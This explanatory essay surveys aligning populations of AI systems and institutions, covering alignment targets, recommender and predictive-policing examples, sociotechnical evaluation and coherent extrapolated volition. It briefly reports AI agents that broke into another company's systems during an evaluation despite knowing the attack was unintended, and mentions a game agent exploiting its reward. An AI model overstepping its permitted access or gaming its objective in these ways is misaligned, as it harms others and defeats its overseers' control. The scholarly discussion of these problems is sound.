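# Aligning whole populations of AI systems and institutions

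## What alignment means for one system and for a population of systems

In AI research, alignment is the degree to which a system behaves in line with what a specified person or group wants or values. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that anyone who starts a machine they cannot easily interfere with afterwards had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. Most research since then has considered one system serving one person or company. Since about 2020, some researchers have proposed studying the alignment of many AI systems together, of the institutions that deploy them, or of civilization as a whole.

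### One assistant and one operator

Suppose a woman has an AI assistant that follows the news for her. Economists have studied this kind of delegation for decades, mostly between people, such as employers and workers or shareholders and managers. The *agent* is the person or thing that acts, and the *principal* is the person, organisation or group it acts for. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) applies these terms to AI and adds *operator*, the entity that creates, runs and controls a system. In practice a company builds the assistant and the woman only uses it, so the operator and the principal are different, but suppose for now that she is both.

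Workers already have goals of their own, so an employer looks for a contract that gives them a reason to pursue the employer's goals, but the operator of an AI system has to supply the system's goals. Korinek and Balwit divide this into three steps, any of which can go wrong. The operator must work out what she wants, convey it to the system, and rely on the system to turn it into the right actions. In one of their examples, a man tells his phone at 11 p.m. to "call Jon", and it wakes his boss instead of his brother, who is listed in his contacts as Jonathan. The man knew whom he wanted to call but failed to convey it to the phone.

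The assistant's *alignment target* is what it should conform to. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six candidates: instructions, intentions, two kinds of preferences, interests and values. If the woman says, "Keep me up to date on the election," the assistant would do something different under each.

- *Instructions*: it does what she tells it to do. It forwards every item that mentions the election, several hundred a day.
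- *Expressed intentions*: it does what she means. She gets a short digest of what has changed since yesterday.
- *Revealed preferences*: it does what her behaviour shows she prefers. She mostly opens furious stories about the candidate she dislikes, so the digest fills up with those.
- *Informed preferences*: it does what she would want if she were rational and informed. Two of her favourite sites invent quotations, which she doesn't know, and the assistant drops them.
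- *Interest or well-being*: it does what is best for her, objectively speaking. She has been reading until two in the morning, so the digest now arrives at breakfast.
- *Values*: it does what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that. It includes the disliked candidate's reply to an accusation, because he is owed a fair hearing, even though she would rather skip it.

Gabriel finds problems with all of these to some degree. An AI may follow instructions too literally. For example, an agent trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions are an improvement, but people intend foolish and harmful things. Revealed preferences have a technical problem, since many different sets of goals would explain the same clicks, and a moral one, since people choose things that hurt them, and those who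 have had little may have learned to want little. Correcting preferences for bad information and bad reasoning requires a criterion that observation alone can't provide, and a perfectly well-informed person may still want to hurt somebody. Stealing may be in someone's interests, but that doesn't entitle them to steal. Gabriel ends up favouring values, or more exactly principles that leave people room to direct their own lives within limits. He concedes that this leaves open which principles to use and who has the right to pick them.

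His discussion of these targets deals mainly with what he calls "one-person-one-agent scenarios". The election example barely fits that description, because under the values reading the disliked candidate has a claim on how the assistant behaves, even though he neither owns nor uses it.

### More principals, and more things to align

Korinek and Balwit use a pair of examples to distinguish *direct alignment*, which concerns what a system's operator wants, from *social alignment*, which also takes other people into account. In both, a developer named Mark builds a model that recommends posts on a social network to maximise user engagement, and the model increases political polarization. In the first, Mark is dismayed, because he cared about polarization all along but gave the system too narrow a goal. The system isn't doing what its operator wants, so this is a failure of direct alignment.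 In the second, Mark finds out about the polarization and carries on. The system does what its operator wants, but it harms other people and nobody has taken that harm into account, so this is a failure of social alignment.

The software and its effects could be identical in the two stories. The only difference is what Mark wants, so an engineer who inspected only the model could not tell which kind of failure this was, or whether there was one.

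LaCroix (2026) argues more generally, in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, that a model may be well aligned relative to one principal and misaligned relative to another at the same time. He divides the relevant people into shareholders, who create, deploy, use or profit from a system, and stakeholders, whom it affects. The groups can overlap, and he expects the worst cases of misalignment where they don't. These categories fit Mark's network a bit awkwardly, because he counts end users as shareholders, and here the users may lose while the company gains.

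The thing being aligned can also be larger than a single AI system. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate, and allow that the values in question may belong to a human, an institution or humanity as a whole. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also apply "aligned" to economies and states, to the degree that these satisfy what humans want, individually or collectively. *Ecosystem-level alignment*, a phrase with roots in this work on human influence, refers to alignment as a property of a whole population of AI systems, people and institutions.

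"Alignment" is applied to everything from a phone assistant to the world economy, so the word risks meaning very little. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) repeats an earlier criticism that the term is an empty signifier, which different parties fill with whatever they are working on. It recommends stating the scope each time the term is used. Anyone making a proposal about a population of systems therefore has to answer three questions before others can agree or disagree with it.

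Alignment can describe a model, a set of models, a company that runs them, a market, or all of these together. A claim about one doesn't automatically apply to the others.

Korinek and Balwit review some well-known definitions of alignment and find that many don't specify whom an AI should be aligned with. Paul Christiano's definition is clear enough on this point, since it counts an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what that operator wants. Stuart Russell's refers to objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own", where "our" could mean all of humanity, some group, or just the person using the AI. Varshney and colleagues offer a scale of whom an AI could be aligned with, running from one person through a small group and a community to everyone. They add that they know of no medium that could include what everyone values without leaving somebody out.

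A bad outcome alone doesn't show that a system was misaligned. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) observes that if nobody fixes the target in advance, almost any harm can count as "unintended" afterwards, so misalignment can explain every failure without helping to predict any. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Given the intentions and knowledge of the time, this would have looked well aligned. If Transformers later caused great harm, the system would count as misaligned in retrospect under a test based on consequences. Courts try to avoid this problem in negligence cases by asking what someone could have known when they acted. Doing the same seems even more necessary for a population of systems, since something is always going wrong somewhere in any large society.

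### One recommender at four levels

In a fuller version of Mark's case, a company runs a social network. Its recommender, the model that decides which posts each user sees, ranks posts by how likely they are to draw likes, comments and shares. Users stay longer and the company sells more advertising, as it wanted. But users lose evenings they would rather have spent on something else, and the public becomes angrier and more divided.

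Korinek and Balwit stipulate the polarization. Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, treat it as an established effect of engagement ranking and cite the attacks on minorities in Myanmar as an example of what it can lead to. Neither work measures how much of the harm the ranking causes. That matters little here, because a small harm would illustrate the levels as well as a large one.

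The *model* level concerns the recommender by itself. The model is aligned with the company, which asked for engagement and got it. One could check this by giving two groups of users different rankings and comparing how long they stay. Whether the model is aligned with the users depends on the target. It follows their revealed preferences rather closely, but it serves their well-being badly, and probably their informed preferences too.

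The next level is the *collective*, a set of AI systems that interact, whether or not the set is itself an agent. A feed seldom has only one AI system. A second model might set the price of advertisements and a third remove forbidden posts, while the people who write posts use AI tools that have learned what the recommender favours. Each system may do its own job well. But as the writing tools produce posts that spread, the recommender promotes them, and the tools adapt again, the feed could become shriller than any one system would have made it.

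That story is invented, but some experimental evidence supports the general pattern. Großmann describes a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, who built both single agents and multi-agent organisations from models trained to follow the written principles of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The organisations met business goals more effectively than the single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He cautions that neither this study nor similar ones established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so the result is only suggestive.

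The *institution* in this example is the company. Hou and Green say such businesses have an incentive to maximise shareholder value. An executive who replaced the recommender with one that got people to bed on time would have to explain the effect on advertising revenue. Korinek and Balwit would call a system that serves the collective interest of the company's workers, shareholders and suppliers socially aligned at the level of that group. A model can therefore be aligned with its company, and the company with its owners, without users being any better off.

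At the level of *society*, the object to be aligned is the whole arrangement of platforms, the public debate on them, the advertising market that pays for them, and the law. Legal compliance does not guarantee alignment at this level because, as Hou and Green note, companies may comply with every relevant American rule on content and still do harm, including in countries that had no part in making those rules. Nor is every loss a sign of misalignment. As Korinek and Balwit point out, competing firms regularly damage each other, and society's norms allow this as long as consumers benefit and the firms obey the law.

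Hou and Green's four levels are easy to confuse with these. They are the individual (with the family), the organisation, the nation and the globe. They mostly classify the people whose values are at stake, so they help with the question of *with whom* something is aligned, whereas model, collective, institution and society classify *what is aligned*. The two schemes can be combined, so one can ask whether a single company is aligned with its home country, and separately whether it is aligned with the world.

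Hou and Green argue that the values at each of their levels affect the levels above and below, and that aligning one level alone pushes the problem into the others. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) look at the same kind of recommender and find the problem between the levels, where a user's wish for connection turns into engagement metrics and eventually into quarterly revenue. People in the field disagree about whether any of this calls for a new kind of alignment target or only for better laws about recommenders.

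### Seven proposals and their answers

Proposals for aligning more than a single system differ in ambition. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) frames alignment as a match between the future of the universe and the will of humanity, with governments and AI agents as means to that end. Critch and Krueger set a much lower standard. They call an AI technology *prepotent* if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way no group of humans could stop, and they call a prepotent technology misaligned if humans could not survive its effects. Kulveit and colleagues focus on whether people keep their influence over the economy, culture and states. Edelman and colleagues want to align AI systems and institutions at the same time with what people value.

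*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone, and proposes governing the agents' dealings with one another inside controlled markets. Of two further proposals, one concerns the variety of values across models and the other collectives that count as agents in their own right. The table below gives shortened answers, and several entries in its last column describe a direction for measurement more than a finished test.

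| Proposal | What is aligned | With whom | How one would tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity as the principal | The future, through every system that shapes it, governments included | Humanity as a whole | Find out what people jointly want and compare what happens with it |
| Survival as the minimum | Prepotent AI, whether one system or many | Humanity as a species | Whether humans can live in the conditions it brings about |
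| Preserved human influence | The economy, culture and the state | Humans, individually and collectively | Whether people can still change what these systems do |
| Co-aligned AI and institutions | AI systems and the institutions around them, at the same time | Individuals and communities, by what they value | Whether those values survive the passage from user to model, company and market |
| Pluralism across models | The range of models in use | Different people and communities, each with their own values | Whether the models differ where people differ, or all fail the same people |
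| Safe networks of agents | The dealings among many narrower agents | The public exposed to the network's risks | Audits, reputation records and oversight of the agents' transactions |
| Aligned group agents | A collective with goals of its own, on which it acts | Whoever the collective acts for | Whether the group's goals, as distinct from its members', match that principal's |

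## Aligning the model or aligning the system around it

A critic could reject all seven proposals by arguing that a target for the whole population of systems may be unnecessary if developers make each model do what its principal wants and the law deals with principals who want harmful things. This critic takes a *model-centric* view, on which alignment is a property of a single AI system relative to its principal. Others favour *sociotechnical alignment*, the view that developers and regulators must align the AI system together with the people, organisations and incentives around it.

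### The case for the single model

Researchers can ask a model the same question ten thousand times, change its training and ask again. Nobody can do this to a society, and an economist who suspects that a market is misaligned has no second copy to experiment on. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, group the usual tests of models into three kinds: people rate a model's outputs, benchmarks score it on fixed sets of tasks, and adversarial testers try to make it fail. Developers use the scores to decide what to change next. Weidinger and colleagues consider such tests insufficient but say the results can give early warning of harm.

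A definition that concerns one model is also easier to apply. Großmann, who rejects the model-centric view, accepts that one can in principle test whether a system departs from a target somebody specified beforehand. He mentions a case from 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had recognised that the attack was unintended and carried on anyway. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called this a "misalignment incident". It could do so without settling what humanity values, and it was clear which company had to answer for the agents.

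The rest of the case concerns conflicts between people. In the second version of Mark's story, he finds out about the polarization and carries on, so the problem is Mark himself. Societies have courts for people who harm others, competition for companies that treat their customers badly, and elections for deciding the rules. These work imperfectly, but voters can remove a government more easily than they could remove a theory of the common good that an AI company had trained into its models.

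Großmann replies that nobody can fully verify even one model. He cites proofs that checking simple properties of common neural networks is computationally intractable in the worst case, and that it is generally impossible to certify from a finite number of observations how a system will behave on an unlimited range of inputs. Rare failures also add up, since a model that goes wrong once in a million requests and handles a hundred million a day goes wrong a hundred times a day. He grants that guarantees may be possible in narrow settings. But none of this favours the wider view, because if a model can't be certified, neither can a larger system that combines it with institutions such as a police force and a city council.

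### Institutions as the safeguard

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, have made the best-known argument for leaving AI's social effects to institutions. They restated it in 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, named after the essay they were explaining. They want people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They argue that a more capable model doesn't change society directly. Somebody has to turn it into a product, other people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to adapt. In a slide presentation of the same thesis, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the early stages with language models, the code editors that companies build on them, and the simple apps that individuals then make. In their view, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather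 than when they develop it, so people can intervene at many points.

A technology can be "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still have severe or unpredictable effects. They point out that most observers were surprised by the harm from chatbots that flatter their users, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted had not materialised. They recommend resilience, meaning institutions that can respond quickly to harms nobody foresaw. They are not against regulation in general, and a reviewer in Jotwell observes that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

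All this only partly helps the model-centric critic. It supports leaving social conflicts to institutions, but on safety, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so doesn't look particularly hard. Someone who believes this has little need for a population-level target or for aligned models.

Großmann agrees that people and institutions mediate the effects of AI, but adds that the institutions change in response to it. Many depend on large-scale action taking time and money. A planning office that can read forty letters of objection might get forty thousand once an AI agent can write them for almost nothing. Every letter could be lawful, and every agent could be doing what its user asked.

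The claim that risks arise at deployment has also become harder to defend since 2025. According to METR's report of August 2026, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a security evaluation, so the harm came from a company's own testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running agents that can reach other people's computers is already a kind of deployment. That would keep the claim true, but intervention would then have to happen inside the developer's laboratory, where courts, customers and voters see very little.

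### Two districts and one patrol

A system can go wrong even when each part of it works. Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with the same amount of crime. By chance, the police have recorded 11 incidents in North and 10 in South. Each day, software sends the city's only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents. The patrol finds one crime a day wherever it goes, and nothing else enters the record.

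| | Recorded in North | Recorded in South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| After 10 days | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| After 30 days | 41 | 10 | 80% |
| After 100 days | 111 | 10 | 92% |

The record now makes North look eleven times as dangerous as South. The forecast has also come true every day, because the software predicted crime in North and the patrol found some there. Reports from residents wouldn't solve the problem. If people in each district reported one crime a day, North would gain two entries a day and South one, so the patrol would still never go south.

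*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out the mathematics of a gentler rule, under which the chance of visiting a district equals its share of the record. The paper represents the record as an urn, which in this example would start with 11 red balls for North and 10 black balls for South. Each day the police draw a ball and visit the district of that colour. If they find a crime, they put the ball back with another of the same colour. Otherwise they only put the ball back.

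When crime is equal in the two districts, North's share of the patrols settles at a random level *x* rather than going to 0% or 100%, so the police won't learn that crime is equal however long they collect data. The probability density of *x* is proportional to *x*¹⁰(1 − *x*)⁹, a beta distribution with parameters 11 and 10. There is about a two-in-three chance that *x* ends up between 42% and 63%, and a 41% chance that South, which started behind, ends up with more patrols than North.

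A full runaway under this rule needs a difference in crime, though a tiny one will do. Suppose a visit to North finds a crime 11% of the time and a visit to South 10% of the time. If North's share of the record is *x*, the probability that the next new entry comes from North is

0.11*x* / (0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)).

At *x* = 50% this comes to 52.4%, and at *x* = 90% to 90.8%. The result is always a little higher than *x*, so the record keeps shifting toward North, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all the patrols go there. If the city had divided patrols in proportion to crime, North would have received 52.4% of them.

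They also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using historical police records and estimates of drug use. The busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the urn model eventually gave it all of them. Giving residents' reports the same weight as patrols' findings reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. These simulations don't establish how far any real police force has drifted. But they favor the software by assuming that patrols and residents record crime at its true rate in every district, which is unlikely in practice.

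The remedy is to discard some of the incident data, which doesn't require altering the forecasting program itself. If the patrol goes to North 90% of the time, the software discards 90% of the incidents it finds there and 10% of those it finds in South. If *x* is the share of the time the patrol goes to North, the number of entries added from North is proportional to *x* × (North's crime rate) × (1 − *x*), and the number from South is proportional to (1 − *x*) × (South's crime rate) × *x*. The shared factor *x*(1 − *x*) cancels, so only the crime rates affect the comparison.

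The engineers found the fault by asking where the data came from, and a test of the forecasts alone would have missed it, though a defender of the model-centric view can fairly say that they did find and correct it. The remedy also depends on how the police use the forecasts. Under the strict rule in the first version of the example, no filter can help, because the patrol never goes to South and there is no data from there to weigh against the rest. The police would have to send cars to South some of the time, against what the software recommends. Ensign and colleagues describe a similar practice among users of PredPol, a program then used in Los Angeles and other cities, who sent officers each day to the areas with the highest predicted rates.

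### Tests that go beyond the model

For a long time, safety engineers assessed a whole system by assessing how each part could fail and adding up the results. Weidinger and colleagues explain that this method developed in industries that handled hazardous materials in confined settings. It suits software less well when people interact with it freely, because harm can then arise even when every part works. Weidinger and colleagues also draw on Selbst and co-authors (2019), who wrote about the errors engineers make when they abstract a system from its setting. One such error is to assume that a tool will still work in a new setting. For example, developers usually train hate speech detectors on conversations between people, so the detectors may work poorly on conversations between a person and a chatbot.

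Weidinger and colleagues therefore propose evaluating AI at three layers, each including more context than the last. For misinformation, researchers would test at the first layer how often a model makes false statements, and study at the second whether people believe them, which depends on who is using the system and whether the product labels its output. The third layer covers effects such as a loss of trust in the news, which may only appear once millions of people use the system. The same three layers can be used to evaluate the patrol.

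| Layer | Methods | What they could find in the patrol example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Ratings by people, benchmarks, adversarial tests | The forecasts come true |
| Human interaction | Behavioural experiments, user studies, monitoring of use | Whether officers follow the forecast or overrule it |
| Systemic impact | Pilot schemes, impact assessments, simulations | The record drifts away from actual crime |

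Most of the safety evaluations of generative AI that Weidinger and colleagues knew of in October 2023 belonged to the first layer. Even there, coverage was patchy. Of 83 evaluations of how systems misrepresent or insult groups of people, 60 dealt only with text. Their count is now three years old, but researchers still use the framework. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement among the people who label data for AI, repeats the three layers and the warning that capability tests alone are not enough evidence of harm in the world.

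Running more tests can't settle what counts as passing. Lazar and Nelson (2023) asked on whose terms people define AI safety, and Weidinger and colleagues concede that evaluators make value judgements when they decide what to measure, how to measure it and what result is good enough. Some of these judgements are poor, as when one test for harmful stereotypes included the word pair "Norwegian" and "salmon". Others are contestable. Ensign and colleagues define effective policing as giving each district the same share of police as it has of crime. People in the part of Oakland with more drug crime might not want 56.7% of the city's drug patrols, even if that is an accurate figure for their area's share of the crime.

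### Where a model's values come from

Even aligning the model itself involves many social decisions. Developers often train models on comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers, or on written principles that the model should follow. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) lists the decisions behind these methods. An organisation chooses the annotators, their pay and the guidelines they follow. It also decides what to do when annotators disagree, and whether another AI system should replace some of them. Researchers may learn which values a finished model reproduces by inspecting it, but not how it came to have them.

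Sarkar and Faik look for the answer in *institutional logics*, a theory from the study of organisations which holds that the family, the community, religion, the state, the market, the profession and the corporation each have their own idea of what is reasonable and who has authority. A company that follows a market logic might hire the cheapest competent annotators, while one that follows a professional logic would want experts. In the first of their method's five steps, an analyst identifies the logics behind an organisation's alignment decisions. The second step checks whether any secondary logic actually guides those decisions or is there only for appearance. The third and fourth trace how the aligned system puts pressure on other fields and how outside pressure changes the organisation. The last links the logics to likely harms.

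They try this out on an invented case. A public university buys an AI tutor from a company, which adapts it using records of past exchanges between students and human tutors. The company keeps control of the training data, the safety principles and the tests. The university can adjust little more than the system's standing instructions and who has access. Official announcements describe the tutor as a complement to human teaching, while internal documents mention savings on graduate students' labour. The graduate students object to losing work and to having their old answers used as training data.

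Sarkar and Faik conclude that professional and market logics both guide the university. They argue that faculty on the oversight committee may protect teaching standards, but that nothing protects the graduate students' jobs or their claims over the data. Their reasoning is less convincing when they count the long contract as evidence that the university's professional commitments are durable, because a university that cared only about savings would also sign one. They also say that the method still needs a real case study. Even so, their example identifies a choice that no test of the software's answers would reveal, between letting human tutors decide when to use the software and using it to replace them.

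### Is "sociotechnical alignment" an umbrella term?

Edelman and colleagues warn that, unless it is specified more clearly, "sociotechnical alignment" could become an umbrella term that gives developers and policymakers little guidance on design choices. The warning comes from inside the field, and Sarkar is a core contributor to their paper. One way to test it is to ask what the police in the patrol example would do next week if they followed different sociotechnical works.

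Ensign and colleagues would have the police filter the data, and they show mathematically why the patrol must sometimes visit South. The police could follow the advice of Weidinger and colleagues by running a pilot and comparing the record with an independent measure of crime, but they would still have to decide how large a discrepancy to accept. An analyst using Sarkar and Faik's method would read the contract with the software company, interview people in the department and produce a list of likely harms, which is useful but not yet a design.

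*Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) sets one of the vaguer aims, which is to align sociotechnical systems with collective welfare. Wa Nkongolo wants regulators to turn values such as autonomy, solidarity and justice into enforceable duties, and he discusses means such as impact assessments, transparency registers and citizens' assemblies. But a police department could hold the assembly and publish the register, and still keep sending its only patrol to North.

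So the charge is a fair criticism of the label, but much less so of the best work done under it. The useful advice comes from a detailed account of one particular loop, and Ensign and colleagues could give it without using the word "alignment". Edelman and colleagues still have the problem themselves. Their alternative relies on *thick models of value*, structured representations of values that record reasons and social context, an approach they describe as "still mostly theoretical".

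### Arguments about a word and arguments about what to build

The disagreement over whether the patrol software is misaligned is mostly about what the word means. Someone with a model-centric view would say that the software did what the police asked and the police used it badly, while someone with a sociotechnical view would call the whole arrangement misaligned. They could still agree to filter the data, send cars to South and check the record every month. Much of Großmann's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is also about the word. He criticises alignment as a goal and they think AI can be controlled without it, but all three want people to watch what AI does after deployment and to make institutions better at responding.

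Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the word the same way. If tests of a model are enough, a company can release it once it passes them. Otherwise, the company also needs evidence about users and institutions, and some of that evidence won't exist until people are using the system. Weidinger and colleagues suggest staged releases and pilot schemes for this reason. Somebody then needs the authority to halt a release partway through, and test results don't determine who should have it.

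Spending would differ too. Two universities could both say they were aligning the AI tutor, but with a fixed budget, one might pay for better answers and the other for a contract that gives its teachers control over the training data.

The most consequential disagreement is about whether to stop developing AI. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards extinction from AI as a real possibility and wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. That condition makes sense if researchers could one day establish alignment in a model and then rely on it. If people have to establish it again in every new setting, as Großmann believes, the halt would never end, and waiting for a solution could delay protections that people need now. Supporters of a halt can reply that correcting problems in each setting works only for harms that leave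 people alive to correct them.

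## Humanity as the principal

Aligning either one model or the whole system around it requires deciding whose wishes count. The most inclusive option is to treat all of humanity as the principal. There are at least four ways to do this. An AI could maximise the sum of people's welfare, do what people would want if they were wiser, respect what a society already agrees on, or follow principles that people have chosen by a fair process.

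Suppose a paint company releases a solvent into a river, and a legislature is considering a bill that would require the company to install a filter. The filter would cost the owners $4 million a year. Without it, 20,000 people downstream will each keep spending $250 a year on bottled water and doctors, for a total of $5 million. The company asks its AI system to defeat the bill by writing to every legislator, with arguments tailored to each one. This is legal, and a system aligned only with its operator would comply.

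### Adding up everyone's welfare

A *social welfare function* scores every option by how good it is for society, and the option with the highest score is chosen. Korinek and Balwit explain that the utilitarian kind adds up the utility of everyone in society with equal weight. In its simplest version, a dollar is worth the same to everybody, so the AI would compare $4 million with $5 million and turn the company down.

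If the solvent cost each resident only $150, they would lose $3 million in total and the AI would take the job, even if the owners were rich and the residents poor. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, depends only on how well off the worst-off person is. If that person lives by the river and the owners pay for the filter, the AI would refuse in both cases. A utilitarian could reach the same result by assuming that a dollar matters more to a poor person. Whoever picks the function therefore settles much of the answer before the AI calculates anything. The AI also needs to know how well off everyone would be under each option, on a scale that allows comparison between people, which is harder than comparing dollar amounts.

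This approach suits the way engineers build AI. Gabriel points out that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, has much the same structure as utilitarianism. He suspects that rights will be harder to build in, because a right is a claim that other people's gains can't outweigh. For example, punishing an innocent person to prevent a riot could be wrong even if it served the collective interest, but an AI that only added up welfare might recommend it.

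### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), a writer on AI risk, proposes correcting people's wishes before an AI acts on them. He imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but not his *volition*, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to all of humanity. It is what people would wish for if they were better informed, thought more quickly, were "more the people we wished we were", and had matured together. The AI acts only where these corrected wishes agree.

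This process uses detailed models of people's minds rather than their votes. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, predicts what people would think after learning new facts, reflecting for a year or growing up for another fifty years. It then looks for agreement, weighing each wish by how strong and settled it is. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Two days later he doubted that these weighting rules belonged in the first version of the program, and he left the correction in the essay.

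Yudkowsky intended coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a starting point that could be replaced with something else, such as a legislature or a different AI, if humanity's corrected wishes favored it. If those wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, he wanted the AI to shut down safely.

If the paint company's owners believe the solvent is harmless, better information might end the dispute. If they know about the harm and don't care, the AI would have to predict whether they would care if they were the people they wish they were. It would have no reason to lobby against the bill if everyone's corrected wishes favoured clean water, and it would leave the matter to the legislature if those wishes still conflicted. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on an AI alignment reference site, gives the example of an AI that should stop a rogue machine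 from turning people into paperclips but shouldn't choose their pizza toppings.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is not meant as a guide for today's assistants. Yudkowsky thinks that someone helping a friend should stop when the friend would no longer readily agree, and he distrusts any politician who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests. Arbital advises against using CEV even for the first very advanced AI, and suggests that a project's members could agree to use it for their second.

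The main argument for CEV is that the programmers have no special right to decide humanity's future and may be badly wrong about morality. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence, Arbital suggests, they would have told it to arrange glorious deaths in battle. CEV would have let them outgrow that wish. But corrected wishes might still be cruel. Yudkowsky admits that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. As a safeguard, Arbital proposes giving the project's contributors a yes-or-no vote on the result, based on their own corrected wishes. This might stop a cruel majority, but it gives the builders a power that nobody else has, which is what CEV was supposed to avoid.

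The rules for bargaining between conflicting wishes matter as well. A note added to the Arbital page in 2023, signed with Yudkowsky's initials, credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in one set of rules, under which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if people can't agree. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 and an empty one 0, then failing to agree is worth

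0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to everybody else. They would do better with an empty future, so the 1% could demand all the resources in return for not carrying out the threat. The note concludes that anyone who couldn't reliably spot this problem shouldn't be implementing CEV, and it allows that this might include Yudkowsky.

### Respecting what society already agrees on

Korinek and Balwit call an AI socially aligned if its choices never contradict the preferences that a society agrees on. This doesn't require anyone to predict what a wiser humanity would want. In their ideal case, society has a complete ranking of all the options and operates the AI itself, so social alignment is the same as direct alignment with society as the operator. But people disagree, and impossibility theorems limit what any voting rule can do about it. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a *partial ordering*,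 a ranking with gaps. For example, a society may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C.

The paint company's AI could send honest arguments, send letters forged in the residents' names, or decline the job. Nearly everyone would rank honest arguments above forgery, but people disagree about whether the AI should make the company's case at all. A socially aligned AI could therefore help with the lobbying as long as it didn't forge anything. This result is modest, and the residents may object that it doesn't address their concerns about the solvent.

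Most of the input already exists in the form of laws, customs and rights, and disagreements become new rules mainly through legislatures, courts and public pressure. These rules usually apply to the operator. Korinek and Balwit want some to apply directly to AI systems, partly because it can be easier to check an algorithm for bias than to check a loan officer. They also expect new capabilities to require new rules. When surveillance took a lot of labour, governments reserved it for important targets, and a legal limit on mass surveillance would have been redundant. With AI, it takes little. Lobbying may also come to take less labour, and a law could require AI systems to state whom they are writing for. The paint company's AI would then have to name the company in its letters.

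Larger groups agree on less. LaCroix argues that if "human values" means only the preferences everyone shares, the term covers almost nothing, while values that do apply universally, such as justice and welfare, are too general to guide a system. Korinek and Balwit are more hopeful about a few large questions. They think nearly everyone wants to avoid human extinction and to keep people involved in the gravest decisions of autonomous weapons. Neither these shared goals nor the universal values offer much guidance on a specific case such as a paint factory.

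### Principles that people could accept as fair

Gabriel thinks developers should look for fair ways to choose principles for AI, rather than for the one true moral theory. Even if someone found that theory, others would reasonably go on disagreeing, and building it into machines would impose it on them. He discusses three fair ways to choose.

One way to align AI with humanity as a whole is to find an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. For example, some people believe in human rights because they hold life sacred, and others because rights have a good record of reducing harm. Rights against violence have wide support but give little guidance on what an AI should do the rest of the time. Rights to things like health care give more guidance but have less support. People also agree to some extent on principles written specifically for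 AI. Jobin and co-authors (2019) compared 84 documents and found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and privacy. But the documents differed on what the principles meant, the largest share came from companies, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia were underrepresented.

Another is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably insist on safety, and might also want opportunities for human control and require AI to give the greatest benefit to the least well off. Someone who didn't know whether she would own the paint factory or drink from the river might let the company argue its case but not let its AI hide what the solvent does.

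The last option is to have people discuss and vote on the principles. This could make the principles legitimate, because people would actually have endorsed them. It would also raise difficult questions, such as whether individuals or states should have the votes.

Developers would then train models on what people had chosen. The paint company's AI might have one principle of respecting its client's freedom to speak and another of not helping anyone injure others. Razeghi argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) that general principles rarely settle how to apply them. He cites evidence that in a substantial share of the comparisons people label for training, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. Someone, or some model, still has to weigh the company's claim to be heard against the residents' claim not to be poisoned. The subtitle of Gabriel and Geoff Keeling's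 *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) similarly describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims.

### Who counts as humanity

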